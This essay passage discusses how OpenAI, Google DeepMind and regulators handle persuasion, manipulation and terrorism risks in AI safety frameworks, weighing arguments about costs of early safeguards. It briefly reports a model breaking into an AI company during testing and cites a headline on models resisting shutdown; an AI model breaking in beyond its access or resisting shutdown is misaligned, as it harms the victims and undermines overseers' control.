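The largest AI companies have frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it now deals with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. Persuasion is measurable, but its effects are mostly gradual and tend to fade.

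The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. He accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasion, but thinks this doesn't excuse the company. Still, the old framework would have done little about mass propaganda. Its highest threshold was a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, whereas mass propaganda works through small effects on many people.

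Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still covers harmful manipulation in version 3.1, dated April 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The threshold is for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls this threshold exploratory. A model that wrote mediocre propaganda at almost no cost might never reach it, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's old threshold.

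*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its safety framework because of a new model's hacking ability and another model's break-in at an AI company during testing. Neither concern involves persuasion, so there is little reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

Instructions for biological and chemical weapons are treated much more strictly. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm from such weapons. There is no similar rule for conventional terrorism, and Heath found that the main frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't treat terrorism as a separate risk. Neither does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss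 of control and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The changes OpenAI called for in *Pacing our model development* were mainly about cybersecurity and monitoring models during training.

Laws on terrorist content apply to what people post, so neither they nor the rules on catastrophic weapons cover a chatbot that privately helps someone plan a stabbing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ban terrorist uses, and Anthropic and OpenAI have included extremism in safety tests of recent models. But these measures don't commit the companies to holding back a model that fails the tests.

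Heath wants regular tests of how terrorists could misuse models, a system for sharing intelligence about such misuse, and government staff who specialise in it. He runs a start-up that works with the results of such tests and is a consultant to OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could benefit from his proposal. Still, regular testing seems proportionate. Withholding a useful model because it might help with a stabbing would give up a lot of benefit and prevent little, since the attacker wouldn't need the model.

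### Is the alarm itself too costly?

Glazzard and colleagues argue that concern about hypothetical AI-enabled terrorist attacks takes money and attention away from more important work, including other counterterrorism and defence against hostile states' cyberattacks, which they think could be a much greater threat. They also warn of what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a danger more plausible the more they hear about it, and so talk about it even more.

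They give two examples. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers were using knives and vehicles. The examples are fair warnings, but a disaster that never happened may have been unlikely all along or may have been prevented. Their article also doesn't consider the Boko Haram interviews, which weaken its claim that terrorists' use of AI has had little effect on operations.

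The usual reply is that rare catastrophes justify early action because safeguards take time to build and are useless once the catastrophe has happened. OpenAI's criteria reflect this reasoning by giving priority to severe, irreversible harms. In Righetti's model, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. A safeguard that prevented just 1 percent of them would save 120 lives a year on average, 20 times the number of people terrorism killed in the EU in 2025. If the estimate is a thousand times too high, the same safeguard would save about one life every eight years.

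The burden of acting early also depends on who bears it. When an AI company blocks detailed help with dangerous viruses, it spends its own money and inconveniences a fairly small number of scientists, who could get access in other ways. It doesn't take police officers away from other cases, as referrals do. An officer who spends a week investigating someone's violent short story isn't available when a worried sister calls about her brother. The argument of Glazzard and colleagues therefore applies much more strongly to referrals.
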